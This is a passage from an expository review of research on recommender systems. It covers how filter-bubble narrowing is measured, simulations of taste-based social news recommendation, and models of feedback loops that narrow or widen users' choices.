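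Comparing people with their own past requires no second group, but it can't separate the recommender's effect from changes in taste or in the catalogue. The starting point can also be misleading, because a service with no data on a new user may begin by recommending a bit of everything. Some narrowing after that comes from the system learning what the user likes, and it is hard to judge from the size of the drop in variety alone whether the narrowing has gone too far.

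### Narrowing inside a category

Results also depend on how finely the researcher divides the items. Suppose half of the videos a man watches are about sport and half are about music. In January the sport is an equal mixture of football, tennis, cycling and boxing, and the music is an equal mixture of four styles. By December he sees only football and jazz. Over the broad categories his entropy is 1 bit in both months. Over the fine ones it has dropped from 3 bits to 1. In general,

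$$H_{\text{fine}}=H_{\text{broad}}+\sum_b p(b)\,H(\text{fine categories within } b)$$

where $p(b)$ is the share of items in broad category $b$. A study that uses only broad categories measures the first term and leaves out the second, which is where all of this man's narrowing took place.

Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024), in *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, call this kind of narrowing a *deep filter bubble*. Their example is a sports fan whose videos narrow from many sports to football, and then to a single team. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a similar case in a simulated user. The user began with an interest in history, watched a video about Soviet leaders, and skipped the next history video because it was about a different topic.

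Sukiennik and colleagues looked for deep bubbles among real people by following 400,000 users of a Chinese short-video app for a year after they joined. The app sorted its videos into 58 broad categories, 326 narrower ones and just over 500 even narrower ones. At each level, the researchers measured *coverage*, the number of categories a person saw in a week divided by the number available.

Coverage of the broad categories fell towards the end of the year, while coverage of the middle level rose and coverage of the finest level stayed roughly constant, which is not how one might expect a deep bubble to develop. A typical user might have dropped music and films for games, but then seen more kinds of game. Coverage was lowest at the two finer levels, but much of this is because the categories are nested, so somebody who sees no sports videos also misses every kind of sport.

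Sukiennik and colleagues also counted how many users were in a "bubble", meaning that they saw fewer categories than the median user that week. This is a poor measure of narrowing over time because the proportion would stay the same if everybody's range halved. At most half of users can be below the median, and the proportion can change only as more or fewer people tie with the median user. The coverage figures are better evidence, but they include only videos that people did not immediately skip, so they partly reflect users' own choices. There was also no comparison group, so the figures can't show that the recommender caused the changes.

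Measured narrowness can also depend on how much people watch. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025), which also compares users with the median, reports that over a week the bubble grew among people who watched fewer than three videos a day but not among more active users. But a person who watches two videos in a day can cover at most two categories at any one level, however varied the recommendations are. Researchers need to compare people who watch similar amounts, or use the same number of videos from each person.

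Changing the level of category detail can even reverse a result. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated shoppers who repeatedly chose from a recommender's suggestions. The entropy of the toys and games that one recommender offered ended lower than it began when measured across 41 categories, but about 50% higher when measured across 191. Both figures are needed to show that the recommender had come to favour fewer kinds of toy but offered more variety within them.

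### How easily a user could leave

A jazz lover who is happy with jazz and one who has been trying for weeks to get something else can have the same low diversity score. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that the filter bubble is worse in the second case, and that a useful measure should depend on what happens when a person tries to get out of it. In one of their tests, changing how simulated users behaved affected the decline in diversity more than changing the recommender did.

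Their measure, *Bubble Escape Potential*, compares the same users under two kinds of behaviour. Feng and colleagues used a language model to play 200 users, with tastes taken from the records of real people. In one run they told the users to broaden their horizons and watch some films that did not match their tastes. In the other they told them to rely on the recommendations and otherwise stick to what they liked. After each of eight rounds, the recommender learned from the users' choices. The score is

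$$\mathrm{BEP}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\sum_u D_{u,t}}{\sum_u D'_{u,t}}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $D_{u,t}$ is the number of categories the recommender shows to user $u$ in round $t$ when the user explores, and $D'_{u,t}$ is the number it shows when the same user is passive. If explorers see 12 categories and passive users see 10, the score is 1.2. A score near 1 means that exploring hardly helps.

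Unlike ordinary diversity scores, this measure holds tastes constant and tests whether the system responds to a change in behaviour. Among the systems tested, those that predicted people's choices more accurately tended to score lower. TiCoSeRec, an accurate system that relies heavily on the order of a person's recent choices, scored 1.24 on film data, while random recommendations scored 1.35.

The random score is odd, though, because a random recommender ignores what users do. Explorers and passive users should therefore get equally varied lists, and the score should be about 1. It probably isn't because Feng and colleagues also set the explorers to be very active and the passive users to be inactive, so explorers looked through more pages and came across more categories. If so, part of the score measures how much people browse, and a fairer test would give both groups the same number of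 pages.

The ratio also doesn't measure how varied the recommendations are overall. A system that shows explorers two categories and passive users one scores 2, while a system that shows them 12 and 10 scores only 1.2. Feng and colleagues found that replacing 30% of a recommender's suggestions with random ones lowered its score slightly, and they concluded that a little randomness does not help people escape filter bubbles. But the score can fall even when everyone sees more. If random items added three categories to everybody's list in the second system, explorers would see 15 and passive users 13, and the score would drop from 1.2 to 1.15. The measure therefore works best alongside a diversity score.

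In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to real video platforms. They trained two simulated users on the viewing records of two real people and let each watch 400 videos. They then reversed the users' habits for another 400, so that each lingered on videos it would previously have skipped. Their version of the score is 0 if the mix of categories stays the same and 1 if the old and new mixes have no categories in common. Bilibili scored 0.34 for one user and 0.27 for the other, and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, scored 0.29 and 0.11. Two users are too few to rank the platforms, but all four feeds changed only partly when the users reversed their behaviour.

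This version measures how much the feed changes, not how much it widens. A feed that went from all comedy to all music would get a perfect 1, although the user had only moved from one bubble to another. A feed that already covered everything might hardly change, and would then score close to 0.

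## How approval depends on taste similarity

People accept any narrowing because a recommender system gives them more items that they like. When a system passes on the choices of similar users, the size of this benefit depends on how similar those users are. The largest services have moved on from looking up similar users, but Nikolakopoulos, Ning and colleagues (2021) describe such methods in *Trust your neighbors* as still highly popular because they are simple, efficient and accurate. From 2009 onwards, a group of physicists, mostly at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, used simulations to explore how the benefit depends on similarity. Simulations have an advantage over real data because the researcher decides what every user likes, and can therefore count the items that a user would have liked but never received.

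### The leader and follower model

*Adaptive model for recommendation of news* (Medo, Zhang and Zhou, 2009) proposes an alternative to sites such as Digg and Reddit, where every reader saw the same front page and an article for a small audience had little chance of being seen. In the model, each user has a fixed number of leaders, usually ten, and receives the articles those leaders approve. The number of followers can range from none to hundreds.

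The system chooses leaders by comparing ratings, which are simply "approve" or "disapprove". If users $i$ and $j$ have both judged $n$ articles and agreed about $m$ of them, their estimated similarity is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{m}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

The part in brackets is a penalty for having few articles in common. Two users who agreed about all four of the articles they both read score 1 × (1 − 1/2), or 0.5. Two users who agreed about 80 out of 100 score 0.8 × (1 − 1/10), or 0.72, and so count as more alike. Users with no articles in common get a tiny positive score to give the system a starting point.

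Suppose Ben posts an article. The system treats him as having approved it and sends it to all his followers, including Ana. In her list, the article gets a score equal to her similarity with Ben, say 0.6. If another of her leaders, with a similarity of 0.5, also approves the article, its score rises to 1.1 and it moves up the list. Ana reads from the top. If she approves the article, the system sends it to her followers. Otherwise, it can reach them only through somebody else. Medo and colleagues compare this to the spread of an epidemic.

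Scores that only ever rise would favour old articles, so the model makes them decay. Once a user has more than ten unread articles, each loses 0.1 at every time step and disappears when it reaches zero. Without decay, good new articles waited far too long for readers, and with very strong decay some vanished before finding any. (Later versions multiply every score by 0.9 at each step instead.)

Each user starts with random leaders. Every ten steps, the system uses the ratings so far to assign each user the most similar leaders it can find.

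To test all this, Medo and colleagues needed simulated readers with tastes. They described each reader by a list of 16 ones and zeros, called a *taste vector*, with a one for each of the six attributes that the reader likes. There are 8,008 ways to choose six attributes out of 16, and the simulation has one user for each. An article takes on the tastes of the user who posted it, and also has a quality $Q$ drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5. A reader's satisfaction is

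$$\Omega=Q\,(\mathbf t\cdot\mathbf a)$$

where $\mathbf t\cdot\mathbf a$ is the number of the article's attributes that the reader likes. The reader approves the article if $\Omega$ reaches a threshold, usually 3. An article with only two matching attributes can get there if its quality is 1.5, while one with four matches and a quality of 0.7 falls short.

The *approval fraction* is the number of approvals divided by the number of articles that users have judged. It rose as the system replaced random leaders with ones whose tastes were similar to the users'. Medo and colleagues compared their model with two other ways of ranking articles, by number of approvals and by the share of an article's readers who approved it. Their model beat both over a wide range of approval thresholds. But when users were easy to please, with a threshold of about 3 or less, ranking by the share of approvals worked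 about as well. Matching by taste therefore helped most when users were demanding, and its benefit also depended on how much their tastes differed.

### Counting what two people both like

Cimini, Zeng and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Taste Affinity in Agent-Based Models for Social Recommendation*, used a version without quality that is simple enough to work out by hand. There are 14 attributes. Each user likes six of them, each item has six of them, and a user approves an item if at least four match. There are 3,003 ways to choose six attributes out of 14, and so 3,003 users and 3,003 possible kinds of item. The number that any one user likes is

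$$\binom64\binom82+\binom65\binom81+\binom66=420+48+1=469$$

or 15.6% of the total. This would be the approval fraction if the system recommended items at random.

If an item is picked at random from those Ben likes, the chance that Ana likes it too depends on how many places their taste vectors differ in. This number is always even, because for every taste Ben has that Ana lacks, she has one that he lacks. The figures in the table are counted directly from the paper's assumptions, not taken from the paper itself.

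| Places where the two taste vectors differ | Users at that distance from Ana | Items that both like | Chance that Ana likes an item Ben likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 259 | 55% |
| 4 | 420 | 163 | 35% |
| 6 | 1,120 | 90 | 19% |
| 8 | 1,050 | 36 | 8% |
| 10 or 12 | 364 | 0 | 0% |

Approval falls steeply as the distance between a user's tastes and a leader's grows. A leader at distance six is hardly better than chance, and one at distance eight is worse. The average distance between two users is about seven, so randomly chosen leaders are no use.

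Even the closest possible leader approves only 55% of the items Ana likes. Ben is such a leader, sharing five of her six tastes. He approves all 49 items that match five or six of her tastes, because they match at least four of his. The other 420 match exactly four of hers, and he rejects the half that match only three of his. He approves the remaining 210, for a total of 259 out of 469.

In the same count, Ben likes 259 of the 469 items that Ana would like. If he were her only leader, he would block the other 45%, even though nobody in the system has tastes closer to hers.

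More leaders would let more through. Suppose Ana has ten leaders, chosen at random from the 48 closest users, and all of them have seen every item. Almost everything she would like then gets approval from at least one of them. Unfortunately, so do about 1,010 items that she would narrowly reject. If the system recommended the lot, her approval fraction would drop to about 32%, lower than with Ben alone. Adding up the scores solves much of this problem. On average, an item that just passes Ana's threshold has the approval of five of the ten leaders, and an item that just misses it has the approval of about two. If she reads only from the top of the list, she will mostly see items she likes. (This again is a count from the model's assumptions.)

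In the full simulation, leaders see only the items that reach them, scores decay and lists have limited room. The system still found leaders whose tastes nearly matched their followers', differing in 2.05 places on average. Even with these leaders, users approved of only 45.8% of the items they received, though this was about three times what random recommendation would achieve. *Recall*, the share of the items a person would like that the system delivers, was 36.9%.

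### Leaders with narrower tastes

So far every user has liked the same number of attributes. Cimini and colleagues also ran simulations in which users differed in their *scope of interests*, liking between four and eight of the 12 attributes. In these simulations, the best leader was someone with slightly narrower tastes than the follower.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Farah have all seen the same 100 films, and Ana likes 60 of them. Ben likes 30 of those 60 and nothing else. Farah likes all 60 and another 30 that Ana dislikes. Ana agrees with each of them about 70 films, so they are equally similar to her in overall agreement, but they are very different as leaders. Ana likes everything Ben passes on, but he passes on only half of what she would like. Farah passes on all of it, along with 30 films Ana dislikes, so Ana's approval fraction with Farah is 67%.

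A system that wants high approval should therefore prefer Ben. Several of the similarity measures that Cimini and colleagues tested do this. One of the best is

$$\frac{|l_i\cap l_j|-|d_i\cap l_j|}{|l_j|}$$

where $l_j$ is the set of items the leader likes, and $l_i$ and $d_i$ are the sets that the follower likes and dislikes. (It also includes a penalty for small samples.) Ben scores 30/30, or 1, and Farah scores (60 − 30)/90, or 0.33. Unlike overall agreement, this measure gives a different result if leader and follower change places.

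Cimini and colleagues then tried the measures on real film ratings from Netflix and the recommendation website MovieLens. They took random groups of 1,000 users and treated four or five stars as approval. They assigned each user the ten most similar users as leaders and counted every film a leader liked as a recommendation.

| How the system chose leaders | MovieLens approval | MovieLens recall | Netflix approval | Netflix recall |
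|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 77.7% | 79.8% | 76.2% | 82.9% |
| Measure that favours narrower leaders | 88.1% | 55.7% | 96.1% | 66.8% |

Random recommendation would have given approval of 61.7% on MovieLens and 59.8% on Netflix, since people mostly rate films they chose to watch and so tend to like them. On MovieLens, favouring narrower leaders raised approval by about ten percentage points but lowered recall by about 24 points.

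The gain in approval is probably overstated, because Cimini and colleagues appear to have used the same ratings to choose the leaders and to score the recommendations. The second measure picks leaders whose liked films the follower also liked, and the approval fraction then counts almost the same thing. In the simulations, where users continually judged new items, the same change raised approval only from 61.5% to 66.3% and lowered recall from 21.9% to 19.3%. The trade-off went in the same direction in all three tests, but its size is uncertain.

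The choice of leaders also affects whose discoveries can spread. On MovieLens, 11.7% of users had no followers when the system chose leaders by overall agreement, and 40.6% had none when it favoured narrower leaders. Users without followers can't pass anything they discover to others through the network. Cimini and colleagues warn that having many such users greatly reduces the diversity of what circulates.

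In the simulations, followers with broad tastes had the highest approval fractions because they like more of what is recommended to them. They also mostly had the lowest recall, because there are more items they would like and their lists are no longer than other users' lists. A user with narrow interests can get most of the items they would like from a few well-chosen leaders.

Medo and colleagues had already noticed that their model favours selective sources. They argued that a renowned news agency joining as an ordinary user would soon lose its followers, because it covers many subjects and most readers would dislike much of its output. A spammer would lose followers in the same way, so the system cannot distinguish a source that is too broad for a reader from one that is bad.

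However, *Emergence of scale-free leadership structure in social recommender systems* (Zhou, Medo and colleagues, 2011) found that the most popular leaders were users with broad interests and accurate judgement. The results differ because the two models define broad interests differently. For Cimini and colleagues, a user with broad interests approves more items. In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, an item can be good or bad on each attribute, and a user with broad interests notices more attributes, so they are less likely to approve an item that is excellent in one respect and poor in the rest. A system that optimises for approval will therefore avoid users with broad interests as leaders if they are undiscriminating and favour them if they are discerning, and real populations surely contain both kinds.

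### Looking for leaders nearby

All of this assumes that the system can find a user's closest matches. Comparing every pair among 3,003 users takes about 4.5 million comparisons, and doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the work. Searching only nearby users, such as the leaders of Ana's leaders, takes much less computation. This also makes sense socially, since people often meet new friends through old ones.

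Cimini, Medo and colleagues (2010) found in *Heterogeneity, quality, and reputation in an adaptive recommendation model* that this local search gets stuck. If Ana has ten leaders and each of them has ten leaders, she has at most 100 candidates. Once none of them is more similar to her than her present leaders, she stops switching leaders, even if her perfect match is three steps away.

The way news spreads makes the trap worse. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2011) explain in *Effective Mechanism for Social Recommendation of News* that local search produces tight clusters and that news tends to stay inside them. Users with nearly identical tastes in different clusters rarely read the same articles, so the system lacks the ratings to detect that they are alike. A user who loses every follower can never regain one by this method, because the system looks for new leaders only among users who already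 have followers.

Adding a little randomness can restart a stalled search. In the version Cimini and colleagues adopted in 2010, the system considers a random user in 10% of cases and searches locally in the rest. It switches leaders only if the new one is more similar. This method found good leaders almost as fast as comparing all users with each other. Wei and colleagues had similar success with a method that draws random candidates until it finds one better than the current leader or reaches a fixed number of attempts.

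Randomness did not always help the system find users with matching tastes. When the 2010 simulation included a few very active users, they quickly attracted many followers, simply because they had rated something in common with nearly everyone. Two users with matching tastes could then end up following different popular users, and the system seldom discovered the match.

Cimini, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Enhancing topology adaptation in information-sharing social networks*, measured how better searching affects approval and each item's reach. They again used 14 attributes, but with a threshold of three matches, at which a user likes 53% of all possible items.

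| Where the system looks for new leaders | Approval fraction | Share of interested users whom an item reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Among all users | 87% | 10% |
| Among leaders' leaders and followers | 87% | 7% |
| Among leaders' leaders | 74% | 4% |
| Among followers | 67% | 28% |
| At random | 74% | 32% |

(The three local searches in the middle also include 10% random candidates.) Adding a user's own followers to the search improved it so much that searching a small neighbourhood worked as well as searching the whole population. A follower often makes a good leader, because if Ana likes what Ben passes on, Ben will probably like what Ana finds.

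The two searches with the highest approval delivered items to few of the people who would have liked them. Cimini and colleagues explain that an item in a tightly knit network has few routes out, so it reaches only a small group, nearly all of whom like it. In a looser network, it spreads further and reaches more people who dislike it. However, searching only among leaders' leaders gave much lower approval than searching everywhere and also the smallest reach of all, so lower approval does not always come with wider reach.

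In the 2011 paper, Cimini and colleagues consider high approval with low reach a good trade-off, because a bad recommendation upsets a user and a missing one does not. They are right about how users feel, but this is also very close to Pariser's worry that people don't know what they are missing. A designer who listens only to complaints will choose the network in which nine out of ten interested people never see an item.

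Approval also depends on the number of leaders, and in these simulations it was highest with about ten. Items hardly spread when there are very few leaders, and the system has too little evidence to match people, while having very many leaders means users get a lot of items they dislike.

### People with several interests

A single taste vector poorly describes someone who loves classical music, hates rap and follows football. In *Adaptive social recommendation in a multiple category landscape*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2012) therefore gave each user a separate taste vector, like the ones above, for each category the user cared about. There were ten categories, such as music, science and sport, and each user cared about one to four of them. Users automatically disliked anything outside their categories.

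Overall agreement worked badly here, partly because it counts shared dislikes. A football fan and a chess player who both ignore opera agree about every opera article, but this doesn't make either a good source for the other. Measures based only on what the leader liked did better, and again favoured leaders with few interests.

This raised approval but reduced variety. Suppose Ana likes music, science and sport, but all her leaders specialize in music. She will like most of what she gets but never receive an article about science or sport. Chen and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of each user's reading across the categories that user cares about. They used natural logarithms, so an even split between two categories scores 0.69 instead of 1.

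| How the system chose leaders | Approval fraction | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 45.3% | 0.58 |
| Measure based on the leader's likes | 54.5% | 0.15 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaders who resemble each other | 53.8% | 0.47 |
| True tastes, which a real system cannot see | 65.5% | 0.76 |

The second row looks like a filter bubble because users read almost entirely within one of their interests, yet the system seems to have improved if judged by the approval fraction. In the third row, when the system considers a new leader for Ana, it applies a penalty by subtracting the average overlap between that person's likes and those of her other leaders, so a second music specialist scores lower than a sport specialist. This recovered most of the lost variety and lowered approval by less than one percentage point. With half the penalty, variety roughly doubled and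 approval hardly changed.

The last row shows the network that Chen and colleagues built directly from users' true tastes. It had the highest approval and the greatest variety. At least in this simulation, people's reading narrowed because the system matched them on incomplete evidence of their tastes, not because it matched them by taste. A likely explanation is that once Ana's list fills up with music, nearly all her new ratings are about music, so the system gets little evidence of who shares her taste in science.

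### When the crowd does better

In the simulations, every user eventually finds good leaders because the system keeps collecting ratings for thousands of steps. A real person who has rated only six films may do better by choosing popular ones. In *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (2017; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2018), Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog worked out when people with similar tastes are a better guide than popularity.

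Analytis and colleagues used data from 14,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes on a website. Such complete data are rare. Most people on a film service, for example, have rated only a tiny fraction of the films. The researchers divided the people into groups of 250 and pretended that each person had heard only some of the jokes, from 5 to 75. They then used the ratings of the rest of the group to predict which of two further jokes that person would find funnier. One strategy copied the ratings of the most similar person, the "doppelgänger". Another averaged the ratings of the ten most similar people, and a third averaged those of the whole group. A "similar crowd" strategy left out only people whose ratings were negatively correlated with the person's own.

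With ratings of only five jokes, the whole group or the similar crowd gave the best predictions for more than four fifths of people. The ten most similar people overtook the whole group after about 15 jokes and the similar crowd after about 35. By 75 jokes, the two crowd strategies were best for only about 10% of people. The doppelgänger was almost never best, because someone who seems a perfect match on a few jokes has often just agreed by luck. The news model's penalty for small samples deals with the same problem, and so does having ten leaders instead of one.

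How much similarity helped also depended on the person. For people with mainstream tastes, the average of the whole group picked the joke they found funnier more than 70% of the time, and some of them never did better by following similar people, however many jokes they had rated. For people whose sense of humour ran against the majority, the group average did worse than chance. They gained from following similar people even with little experience, especially if others varied a lot in how closely they shared their tastes. Like-minded recommendation therefore helps most where a popularity chart works worst, and may offer people with mainstream tastes nothing beyond what the chart would.

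Someone whose ratings are a good guide for others also needs to have tried many things. In *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*, Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) used ratings of 1,978 Bordeaux wines by 14 professional critics or publications and 120 amateurs to test whose ratings best predicted which of two wines an amateur would prefer. A system that used only critics' ratings was right over three percentage points more often than one that used only amateurs'. Even the single most similar critic's ratings predicted preferences better than those of a panel of similar amateurs.

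For most of the amateurs, though, the person with the most similar ratings was another amateur. That apparent similarity was less trustworthy because the typical amateur had rated fewer than 5% of the wines, while the critics had rated about half. The critics were also more consistent, and on average their ratings were closer to an amateur's than other amateurs' ratings were. Wine may be a special case, since few amateurs can afford to taste widely. In an earlier study of films, thousands of ordinary viewers gave slightly better predictions than selected critics.

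The wine study also measured taste homophily as the share of advice that people get from their own group. When the system could consult everyone, amateurs got less than half of their advice from other amateurs, although amateurs made up about 90% of the population. Critics got most of their advice from other critics. A system that links people with similar ratings can therefore connect different kinds of people, provided that their ratings agree.

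### What the models leave out

Users' tastes do not change in the news simulations. Cimini and colleagues (2013) acknowledge that leaders might change what their followers like, but assume that any such change is too slow to matter. Models in which tastes do change can give quite different results. The simulated users also all react to a recommendation by the same rule. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) found much more variety among real people. When a question had no correct answer, they used other people's choices in many different ways, and some had such strong preferences that they ignored those choices.

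The evidence the system collects is also skewed. Ben passes on only what he likes, so Ana seldom judges anything he has rejected. Her ratings can quickly show that she dislikes some of his favourites, but they are much less likely to show that she would have loved something he turned down. Cimini and colleagues point out this imbalance and conclude that similarity measures should rely mainly on what the leader likes. That is sensible for estimating approval, but it gives the least weight to items that Ben rejects and Ana would have liked, and missing those items lowers her recall.

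The approval fraction has the same limitation, because it counts only items that people have seen and judged. A service can calculate it from its own records, but it cannot calculate true recall, since nobody knows what Ana would have thought of the films she never came across. Even the recall figures for MovieLens and Netflix cover only films that users had found and rated for themselves. The 79.8% that her leaders delivered and the 20.2% that they missed both exclude films that Ana would have liked but never heard of.

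## Whether repeated recommendation narrows choices over time

If Ana watches the documentary that reached her through Ben, the service records her choice and uses it to pick more films for her. This is a *feedback loop*, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour shapes later recommendations. The worry is that the loop could turn a slight preference into a narrow range of choices. In simulations, choices have narrowed, widened or stayed the same, largely because researchers made different assumptions about people.

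### One turn of the loop

*T-RECS* (2021), which describes software for simulating recommender systems, sets out a feedback loop that many models share. The system predicts how much each user will like each item and shows each user a list based on those predictions. The user picks something from the list according to their real tastes, which may differ from the predicted ones. The system records the pick, updates its predictions and starts again. Some researchers also add random items to the lists to represent things people come across elsewhere.

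A click reflects both the user's tastes and the system's earlier recommendations, but the system usually treats it as evidence of taste alone. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this *algorithmic confounding*. It also affects tests on old data. MovieLens used collaborative filtering to recommend films while it collected its ratings, so collaborative filtering will probably look good in tests on those ratings.

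In an invented example, Ana likes thrillers and documentaries equally, but six of the first ten films she watches happen to be thrillers. If the service fills its next list in the same proportions and she picks from it at random, there is a 60% chance that she watches another thriller. On average her record stays at 60%, so the loop has preserved an accident without enlarging it. Now suppose the service favours whatever is ahead, by giving each kind of film space in proportion to the square of its share in the last round. If her viewing follows the lists, thrillers fill 69% of the next one, 84% of the one after and 96% of the one after that. (Fleder and Hosanagar's two-product recommender, which always suggested the leader, is an extreme case.)

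Ana could reverse this narrowing by looking for documentaries whenever she tires of thrillers, or speed it up if each thriller makes her want another. So the effect of the loop depends on both how the system uses its records and how she reacts to its recommendations.

### Training on influenced behaviour

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items arrive in each round, and every user picks one item per round, never the same one twice. Users can foresee 98% of an item's value to them on average, so they hardly need advice. What sways them is the order of the list. Each user picks the item with the highest value of

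$$n_i^{-0.8}\,P_{ui}$$

where $P_{ui}$ is the part of item $i$'s value that user $u$ can foresee and $n_i$ is the item's place in the list. An item in tenth place has to look more than six times as good as the one at the top before the user will pick it.

In their simulation, Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender, based on popularity, items' attributes, matrix factorisation and the choices of a user's friends. They also included a random order and an *ideal* ranking by each item's true value to the user. People with similar tastes should often pick the same things, so some overlap is desirable. The researchers therefore paired each user with the one the system identified as most similar, measured the overlap between their picks, and compared it with the same pair's overlap under ideal recommendations.

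When each system learned from users' behaviour only once, halfway through 100 rounds, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back. When the systems relearned every round, including from behaviour they had already influenced, the overlap kept rising under all four systems, with no matching gain in value for users. Randomly paired users also became more alike than they should have, most under the popularity recommender and least under the attribute-based one.

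*T-RECS* reconstructs this simulation from its published description, with 400 runs per recommender instead of the original ten. Users again became much more alike with repeated training. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the reconstruction kept the original assumptions about people.

Two of Chaney and colleagues' conclusions are less secure. Users who got poor value tended to overlap unusually heavily with their nearest neighbour, which Chaney and colleagues treat as a sign that growing similarity between users harms people with minority tastes. But both the poor value and the overlap might occur because the system wrongly estimated those users' tastes. They also conclude that users consume a narrower range of items, but the simulation only showed users becoming more alike. Every user ends up with the same number of different items under every system, and the simulation did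 not measure how varied each user's items were.

In an early test, weighting the records to correct for the system's own influence gave users more value and made them less alike. If this result holds up, some of the damage comes from how designers use the data rather than from personalisation itself.

### Staying near what one knows

People who can foresee 98% of an item's value are rather unlike most people choosing a film. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulated users who are much less sure. There are 200 items arranged in a ring, with similar items next to each other, and each user tries 20 of them. The value of item $n$ to user $i$ is

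$$x_{in}=v_{in}+\beta v_n$$

where $v_n$ is a common value that everybody shares, $v_{in}$ is personal taste, and $\beta$ sets how much the common part matters. Trying an item reveals its value and gives a hint about its neighbours. The hint gets weaker with distance: the correlation between two items $d$ steps apart is $\rho^d$.

The paper works through an example with a ring of four items and $\rho=0.5$. At first the user expects a value of 0 from every item, and tries one. If it turns out to be worth 0.5, the user then expects 0.25 from each neighbouring item and 0.125 from the one opposite, so the user picks a neighbour next.

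If the first item is worth −0.5, the user expects −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from the item opposite. Somebody who cares only about expected value crosses the ring. But a cautious person also dislikes uncertainty, and rates an item at

$$\mu-\tfrac12\gamma\sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ is its expected value, $\sigma^2$ is the uncertainty about it and $\gamma$ is the strength of the person's caution. The uncertainty is 0.75 for the neighbours and 0.94 for the item opposite. If $\gamma$ is above 4/3, the user picks another item like the one they have just disliked. It will probably be poor, but at least they know roughly how poor.

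In the full simulation, users without a recommender chose items closer and closer together. The recommender shows users the common value of every item, which led them to good items in parts of the ring they had never tried, so each user's choices spread out. But because everyone got the same information, users also became more like each other than they were without recommendations. When similar items had unrelated values ($\rho=0$), users had no reason to cluster, and the recommender made no difference to variety.

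Recommendations also made users better off on average, though less so when their own experience was already a good guide to similar items. The variety of users' choices was a poor sign of how well off they were. Among users who had no recommender and were not averse to risk, those with the most varied choices tended to be worse off, because they had kept moving on to different items after disappointments.

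The recommender in Aridor and colleagues' model has the correct common value of every item from the start and never learns from clicks. Only the users learn, so the errors that build up in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues cannot occur. Aridor and colleagues show that good information can lead people to choose things outside their habits, but a real system has to get that information from people whose habits may already limit what they choose.

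### When better information narrows

Anwar and colleagues also gave their 1,000 users imperfect knowledge, but good information about genre had the opposite effect. Each item has a quality and a genre, which is a point on a line, and each user has a favourite point on that line. An item's value to a user is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's favourite point. Users have only rough impressions of quality and genre, which they combine with information from the recommender. They do not learn about similar items from the ones they try.

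The table compares each kind of recommendation with none.

| What the recommender tells users | Variety within a person's choices | Difference between people |
|---|---|---|
| Each item's true genre, with or without its true quality | Falls | Rises |
| Each item's true quality only | Rises | Falls |
| How many people have consumed each item, with or without extra weight for similar users | Hardly changes | Falls sharply |
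| How popular each item is compared with others in its genre | Rises | Falls |
| Which items seem both good and unusual | Rises | Rises |

The third row covers collaborative filtering. Most users have tastes near the middle of the line, so items there collect the most views. The system then promotes those items, which brings them more views. Average variety was unchanged, but people with mainstream tastes ended up with a narrower range than they would have had without recommendations. People with unusual tastes ended up with a wider range because the system pulled them towards the blockbusters, though they may not have wanted this.

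Complete information made each person's choices narrower in the simulation by Anwar and colleagues but more varied in the model by Aridor and colleagues. The results differ because the two models assume different behaviour from users without help. In the simulation by Anwar and colleagues, these users stray from their favourite genre by mistake, and accurate information prevents the mistakes. In the other model, they stick to what they have already tried, and information gives them a reason to try something else. Real people presumably do both, perhaps sticking to the familiar when a bad choice is expensive and straying when it wastes only three minutes.

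### Interests that feed on themselves

A loop can do more if it changes what people want. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, examined how one user's interest in an item changes as a service keeps showing it. In the simplest version, each showing changes the interest $\mu$ by the rule

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1+k)\,\mu_t+b$$

and nearly everything depends on $k$. To take some invented values, if $k=0.1$ and $b=0$, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and to 117 after fifty. If $k=-0.1$ and $b=0.05$, it sinks to 0.67 after ten and settles at 0.5. In the first case, the appetite grows with feeding. In the second, the person gets used to the item and goes on liking it mildly.

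Real reactions vary from day to day, so Jiang and colleagues also proved results for interests that change partly at random. Under *weak degeneracy*, interest passes any given limit at some point but may come back. This happens if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and of falling when it is below. Under *strong degeneracy*, interest goes to one extreme and stays there. This requires a limit on the size of each change. Each showing must also, on average, raise interest by at least a fixed amount in people who are already very keen on the item, and lower it by at least a fixed amount in people who strongly dislike it.

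Jiang and colleagues call these conditions very mild. That is fair for weak degeneracy, since given unlimited time, even someone who steadily tires of an item will eventually have an improbable run of days when their interest grows. It is less fair for strong degeneracy, which requires interest to keep producing more interest without levelling off. A sceptic would mainly dispute that assumption.

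They then simulated a service that shows a user five items at a time from a stock of 100. The more an item interests the user, the more likely the user is to click it. A click changes that interest by a small step, and ignoring the item changes it by the same step in the other direction. For about half the items, a click raises interest, so interest can keep moving in the same direction. For the rest, a click lowers it, and interest tends to drift back towards the middle.

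Unless the service chose items at random, it soon showed little besides the five that most readily increased the user's interest. A system that knew the user's current interests exactly drove them to extremes faster than two systems that had to learn from clicks. A system that knew which items would increase the user's interest most quickly was the fastest of all, and it would also collect the most clicks in the long run.

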